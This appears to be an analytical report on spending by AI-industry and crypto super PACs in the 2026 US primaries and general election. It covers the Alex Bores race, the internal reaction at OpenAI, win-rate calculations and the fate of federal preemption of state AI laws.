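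Published totals differ mainly because reporters counted different groups. Sledge gives $21.3 million for Leading the Future and Public First combined, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives a similar figure of roughly $13 million. Adding Larsen's committee and Dream NYC brings spending for Bores to the "nearly $19 million" that Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported, and total spending for and against him to about $27 million.

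Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's share at about $15 million. That figure is too high to be consistent with The Intercept's total, and may include spending by an allied committee such as Dream NYC.

Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Some joined in because of the super PAC's attacks. Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's main donors, and has invested in Anthropic. He said his decision to join in "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates".

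### The result

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second with 35%, and Schlossberg received 11%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

Leading the Future achieved its immediate aim of keeping Bores out of Congress. NOTUS called the result one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. The loss also disappointed Public First, which had spent about two-thirds of its money up to then on backing Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said Public First had wanted to be able to claim it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

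It is much less clear that the attacks caused Bores's defeat. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Lasher was expected to win. He had endorsements from Nadler and Hochul and money from Bloomberg. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin also found it telling that the network did not celebrate.

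Bores's rise in the polls is weaker evidence than Calvin suggests. State legislators entering a crowded race often start in single digits, and Bores later benefited from about $19 million in outside support. Leading the Future's attacks brought him some of that money and much of his national attention, but the ads themselves may still have lost him votes.

A March poll had Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against him by then, so about three-quarters of its spending came later. The timing is consistent with the later ads hurting him, but Public First Action supplied the poll, his lead was tiny, and Lasher had other advantages.

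The network's choice of district also made its victory less valuable. Before the vote, Carson told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's side would "win either way". Congress gained a supporter of AI safety laws, though Lasher had done less than Bores to promote them and might spend less time on them.

For Fairshake's tactic to work, other politicians had to fear becoming the next target. Kovacevich said the campaign was meant to warn anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Before the result was known, White similarly said that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law and that the winning side would use its victory to threaten others.

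Bores's defeat did little to make that threat more convincing. He became nationally known, received more than twice as much outside support as opposition, and nearly won. On the same day Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate after criticizing AI super PACs. Still, few state legislators could expect $19 million in help, and Kovacevich doubted there would be another fight like this one. A legislator without rich allies might reasonably still fear $8 million in attack ads.

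### The network's other primaries

In most of its other primaries, Leading the Future supported a candidate instead of attacking one. It had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, about a third of it against Bores.

| Candidate | Seat | Support from the network | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (Democrat) | Illinois 2nd District | $1.4 million | Lost |
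| Melissa Bean (Democrat) | Illinois 8th District | $1.1 million | Won |
| Chris Gober (Republican) | Texas 10th District | $747,000 by late February | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann (Republican) | Texas 8th District | $511,000 by mid-March | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough (Republican) | Texas 32nd District | Almost $130,000 by mid-March | Won after the runner-up withdrew |

The totals for the Illinois candidates come from Citation Needed and those for the Texans from The Texas Tribune. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries and two had yet to face theirs, according to CNBC. Only Jackson had lost. The network's win rate in the decided races was therefore 96%, even higher than Fairshake's in the 2024 general election.

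Public First did almost as well, losing only the Bores race out of 11. Both networks could win nearly everywhere despite their opposing aims because they rarely supported opposing candidates. Kovacevich pointed out that AI super PACs usually backed incumbents, who seldom lose. Leading the Future spent about $1 million each on two sitting New York congressmen, Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle. Its record in Texas is somewhat more impressive because most of its races there were for open seats, but American Mission also backed candidates who were already strong.

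### The reaction inside OpenAI

OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future in a blog post after its employees objected to the network. Coinbase, by contrast, had used a blog post to publicize its gift to Fairshake.

An OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff had been raising concerns for weeks about the company's links to the super PAC. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane to clarify the relationship. They were also unhappy with some of OpenAI's policy positions, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability. Lehane told reporters around this time that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics" of Leading the Future.

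OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. OpenAI said it did not direct the network or have "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group represented its views. It also criticized "astroturfing", the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement. Build American AI's admission about its vendor's fake accounts came days later.

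Some employees welcomed the statement. One researcher, Shantanu Jain, said staff could now show it to people who worked for members of Congress. But OpenAI did not mention Lehane's part in creating the network. Nathan Leamer, who had named OpenAI as one of Build American AI's funders, told Transformer that "the corporate funders all have a say" and that they dealt directly with Vlasto and Moffatt. The network's spokesman said Vlasto and Moffatt made all the decisions.

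FEC filings support OpenAI on the question of donations to super PACs, since they list the Brockmans as donors and not the company. Its claim to have no role in directing the network is harder to assess. What Leamer wrote conflicts with that claim. He ran one part of the network and may have known little about how its main donors dealt with its leaders, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate OpenAI's role. Even if OpenAI had no formal control, its president was one of the network's largest donors, so the network's leaders had good reason to care what he thought.

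Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported in July that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and another $200,000 to Dream NYC, the committee that supported Bores. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

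These gifts did little to narrow the funding gap. By the end of June, Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000, or 1% of what Leading the Future's lead committee had raised. But the gifts made the disagreement inside OpenAI public. It was unusual for a company's researchers to spend large sums opposing a political network that their president had helped fund.

The Brockmans had meanwhile stopped giving. Leading the Future had said that they would contribute $50 million, and told the New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. In a Slack message to staff in June, Greg Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" that the network kept reflecting on the company and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The Times reported the message on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan,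 2026).

Guardrails Alliance attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages, credits the employees in its headline. Brockman's explanation supports this, since he called the network a distraction for people at the company. Neither the New York result nor the news of employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance can have been the reason. Brockman sent his message ten days after OpenAI's statement and almost two weeks before the primary, and the news of the gifts did not come out until July.

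Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars, but it had lost $25 million of the $100 million it expected from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. If its leaders had already counted that $25 million and Andreessen Horowitz's February payment in the $125 million they announced in January, the two sums would account for about two-thirds of the gap between the announced total and the total in the filings.

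## The November 2026 results of both networks

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the crypto and AI industries lost most of the competitive races they had spent money on. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve such races with a known winner by the next morning, and the side the industries backed had lost nine of them. Most of the industries' money in these races came from crypto, because Leading the Future had largely avoided close races after the primaries.

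### Leading the Future's safe seats and Darline Graham

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan's summary of WIRED reporting. It had spent more than twice as much on primaries by the end of June. Public First also limited its general election spending. Sledge calculated in late October that the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

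Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, so it did not lack money. It may have been saving for later elections, as Fairshake did in 2024. But hostility to AI is also a good reason to prefer safe seats, where an unpopular supporter does a candidate less harm.

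The one large exception was Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican who in July had filled the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. The network supported her through a primary runoff and then against Annie Andrews, a Democratic pediatrician. According to Citation Needed's tracker in early December 2026, the network spent $5.2 million on her, more than three times what it spent on any other candidate it supported.

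Earlier figures were lower. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported $4.5 million on 30 October, and Stan reported $4.8 million on 5 November. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses filings up to 11 November, lists only $2.3 million because it counts American Mission alone. Building the Future, the network's committee for data center supporters, spent $2.5 million in total, which brings the sum to Stan's $4.8 million.

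Andrews won by about five points, according to Raw Story's *Red-state GOP descends into civil war* (2026). No Democrat had won a Senate election in the state since 1998.

The network had also spent $509,000 helping Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st District. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that some OpenAI employees fund, spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. The races of two other Republicans the network supported, Jay Feely in Arizona and Aaron Flint in Montana, were still too close to call on 4 November.

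### Fairshake's year

Fairshake spent money in close races. The crypto industry spent $64 million on Ohio's special Senate election, nearly five times as much as on any other race that year. About $40 million of it supported Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, and $24 million opposed Sherrod Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Fairshake had claimed credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, but this time he won decisively.

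| Contest | The industry's aim | Crypto spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate, general | Elect Jon Husted (R) over Sherrod Brown (D) | $64 million | Failed |
| Nebraska Senate, general | Defeat Dan Osborn (independent) | $13.5 million | Succeeded |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | Defeat Juliana Stratton | $10.3 million | Failed |
| Kentucky Senate, Republican primary | Nominate Andy Barr | Nearly $8 million | Succeeded |
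| Illinois 7th District, Democratic primary | Defeat La Shawn Ford | $2.5 million | Failed |
| Florida 24th District, Democratic primary | Defeat Oliver Gilbert | $2.1 million | Failed |
| Wisconsin 1st District, general | Re-elect Bryan Steil (R) | $1.9 million | Failed |

Steil's defeat mattered more than the loss of one seat usually would, because he chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets and the crypto industry lost an ally with direct influence over its legislation. Fairshake also backed another Republican incumbent who lost, Bill Huizenga of Michigan. Its one success in a competitive general election was in Nebraska. The incumbent there, Pete Ricketts, sits on the Senate Banking Committee and had voted for the CLARITY Act, but his challenger, Osborn, had also spoken positively about crypto.

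The industry did better in primaries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that its super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and that $30.8 million of that, or 64%, helped winners. Barr, whom Leading the Future had supported too, with $883,000, went on to win the Kentucky Senate seat. But Stratton, Ford and Gilbert also won in November, so Congress will have three new Democrats whom the industry tried to keep out.

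### The win-rate arithmetic

A Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, "a roughly 92% success rate". White's overall count is almost the same, but she separates the races that were in doubt from the rest.

| Count | Races | Successes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's spokesman, all races | 93 | 86 | 92% |
| White, Fairshake's candidate favoured | 74 | 74 | 100% |
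| White, competitive races | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| White, both groups together | 92 | 84 | 91% |

White does not explain why Fairshake has one more race and two more successes. Some of the gap may come from late results, since a few of the industry's races were still undecided when she published on 13 November. The rest may depend on what counts as a success. Several candidates won primaries with help from crypto super PACs and then lost in November, and a network could fairly count those primaries as victories. The gap is too small to matter much, because the two sides mainly disagree about whether easy races should count.

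White's *Election results* classes a general election as competitive if forecasters rate it "Toss-up" or "Lean". Primaries rarely have such ratings, so deciding who was the favourite takes more judgement. Early money can also make a candidate the favourite, in which case White's method would give Fairshake too little credit.

Still, winning 10 of 18 races is unimpressive, since a network that chose sides by coin toss in 18 even races would do at least that well about 41% of the time. Fairshake won one of its four competitive general elections, so it must have won nine of its other 14 contests, or 64%. It did worse by money than by races won, because about half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side.

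Early general-election results put Fairshake's success rate below the 92%. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, reported 29 successes in 34 races (85%) as of 4 November, with several races undecided. Three of the six House candidates on whom Fairshake had spent at least $1 million had won by then.

Fairshake's public statements focused on Nebraska. Its spokesman, Geoff Vetter, told Lang and Price that Fairshake was "proud to have helped Sen. Ricketts weather the waves of a hard-fought cycle". He also said that new and current members would have to choose whether to "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress", which sounds much like the network's warnings after 2024.

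Leading the Future's win rate is just as easy to misread. The network made $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races. It spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores and $5.2 million supporting Graham, together 36% of the total. The other 48 races averaged about $500,000 each. By early July the network had won 25 of its 26 decided primaries, which is the best evidence for a claim of success. Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his primary, and Graham and Buckhout lost in November, so the network's final win rate across the 50 races is at most 94%.

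PaidForPolitics calculates that 69% of the $6.8 million spent by supporters of lighter AI regulation in decided general elections went to the winning side. That calculation leaves out Building the Future's $2.5 million. If nearly all of that money went to Graham, as the totals above suggest, including it lowers the share to about half.

Leading the Future's record in close contests therefore depends heavily on Bores's defeat, its most expensive success. But the seat went to Micah Lasher, who also supports AI safety laws. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it is a rival with an interest in saying so, and some of its own candidates also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

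### Why their candidates lost

The national swing to the Democrats explains most of the general-election losses. Besides Ohio and South Carolina, the party took Republican Senate seats in Iowa, Texas, Maine, North Carolina and Kansas (Walker, 2026, *Democrat Annie Andrews Will Take Over Lindsey Graham’s South Carolina Senate Seat*). AI groups had spent only $81,000 supporting the Republican incumbent in Kansas, so their support is very unlikely to have caused his defeat.

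Brown lost in 2024, when Trump carried Ohio easily, and won in 2026 although the crypto industry spent far more. He faced a different opponent in 2026, but the political climate had also changed, and Ohio's Republican candidate for governor, the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy, lost on the same day.

Supporting both parties did not protect the networks from this swing, because the general-election candidates they spent the most on were Republicans. Over the whole campaign, Fairshake's network spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million on Republicans and $10.6 million on Democrats. Fairshake's three losing candidates in competitive general elections were all Republicans, as were Graham and Buckhout.

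Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that, in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. This counts against reading the results mainly as a verdict on AI regulation, because such a verdict should have favored Public First's Republicans over Leading the Future's.

Graham lost after running about 10 points behind her party's candidate for governor, according to *South Carolina rejects the senator Trump hand-picked* (Gioino, 2026). A Republican who had matched that candidate would have kept the seat. Graham had been a senator for only a few months, and Trump had chosen her over more experienced politicians. Representative Ralph Norman, who lost the runoff to her, said the president "should not have gotten involved". Other Republicans blamed her late brother's staff for encouraging her to run. Her campaign manager disputed the criticism and pointed out that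 she had beaten the rest of the primary field.

But the 10-point gap could also reflect hostility to data centers. In an August debate Graham said, "We need to build data centers." Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. An outside group supporting Andrews ran an ad claiming that data centers were "bankrolling" Graham's campaign "so they get no regulations". Leading the Future's money gave its opponents material for that attack. No published analysis separates the attack's effect from that of Graham's inexperience.

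Data centers were almost certainly unpopular. Rouhandeh cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area. On election day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes are better evidence than the Senate results because people voted on data centers directly, without party labels. But communities that hold such votes are probably more opposed than most, and a voter can reject a local data center and still vote for a Republican senator.

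Democratic campaigns clearly believed the issue would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies accountable, and estimated the ads' cost at $60 million. It found that Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the industry, treats the campaigns' message testing as proof that the ads would work, but the testing shows only that professionals expected them to work. Measuring the ads' effect would require comparing these races with similar ones that had no such ads, which the group does not do.

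The last explanation is that voters dislike industry money itself. One ad attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC, and Lang and Price report that some progressives won Democratic primaries after attacking their opponents' ties to crypto. Spenders outside both networks also did badly. Elon Musk was by far the largest donor of the midterms, giving more than $400 million, but his candidate lost the Texas Senate race. Gioino (2026) also reports, in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, that two billionaires lost their own campaigns.

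This explanation is hard to separate from the Democratic swing, since much of the money on the losing side supported Republicans. Where party mattered less, candidates with industry money often still won. Barr won his primary with nearly $8 million from crypto groups, and the Democrat Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after getting $977,000 in primary support from a committee funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Attacking a candidate's donors may work best when voters already dislike what the donors want.

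Even in a better year for Republicans, the ads might have moved few votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) examined 49 field experiments, which compare the choices of randomly selected voters a campaign tries to persuade with those of other voters. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Campaigns could sometimes persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party labels.

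Most of these experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television, where super PACs spend much of their money. An average effect of zero also does not rule out an effect large enough to decide a very close race. But the pattern fits Fairshake's better record in primaries, and it suggests that spending $64 million in Ohio was a poor investment, because both candidates were well known and the parties had already spent heavily.

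This makes Leading the Future's retreat to primaries and safe seats look more sensible, but the content of its ads is harder to defend. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that ads from both AI networks largely avoided AI. Fairshake's ads had avoided crypto, which worked when few voters cared about it. In 2026, the same approach let Leading the Future's opponents define what the network wanted.

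### Federal preemption and state AI laws

Congress has not passed the law the network wants, a single national framework in place of state laws. The Next Web (2026) still described this as the industry's central demand in July. Both attempts in 2025 failed while Republicans controlled the House and the Senate. From January, supporters of federal preemption will need Democratic votes in both chambers.

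The White House has been more helpful. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Leading the Future can claim little credit for this one, because Trump had called for a single federal standard in July 2025, a month before the network launched.

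States have continued to pass AI laws. California's governor signed a transparency law for large AI developers in September 2025, too soon after the network's launch for it to have had much influence. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The network eventually supported the New York and Illinois laws, which makes them less clearly defeats, but it had set out to prevent this kind of state-by-state regulation.

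The next Congress will include more members who want strict AI rules. As a Colorado state legislator, Rutinel sponsored what Curi calls the country's first comprehensive AI bill. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election. He wants a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI.
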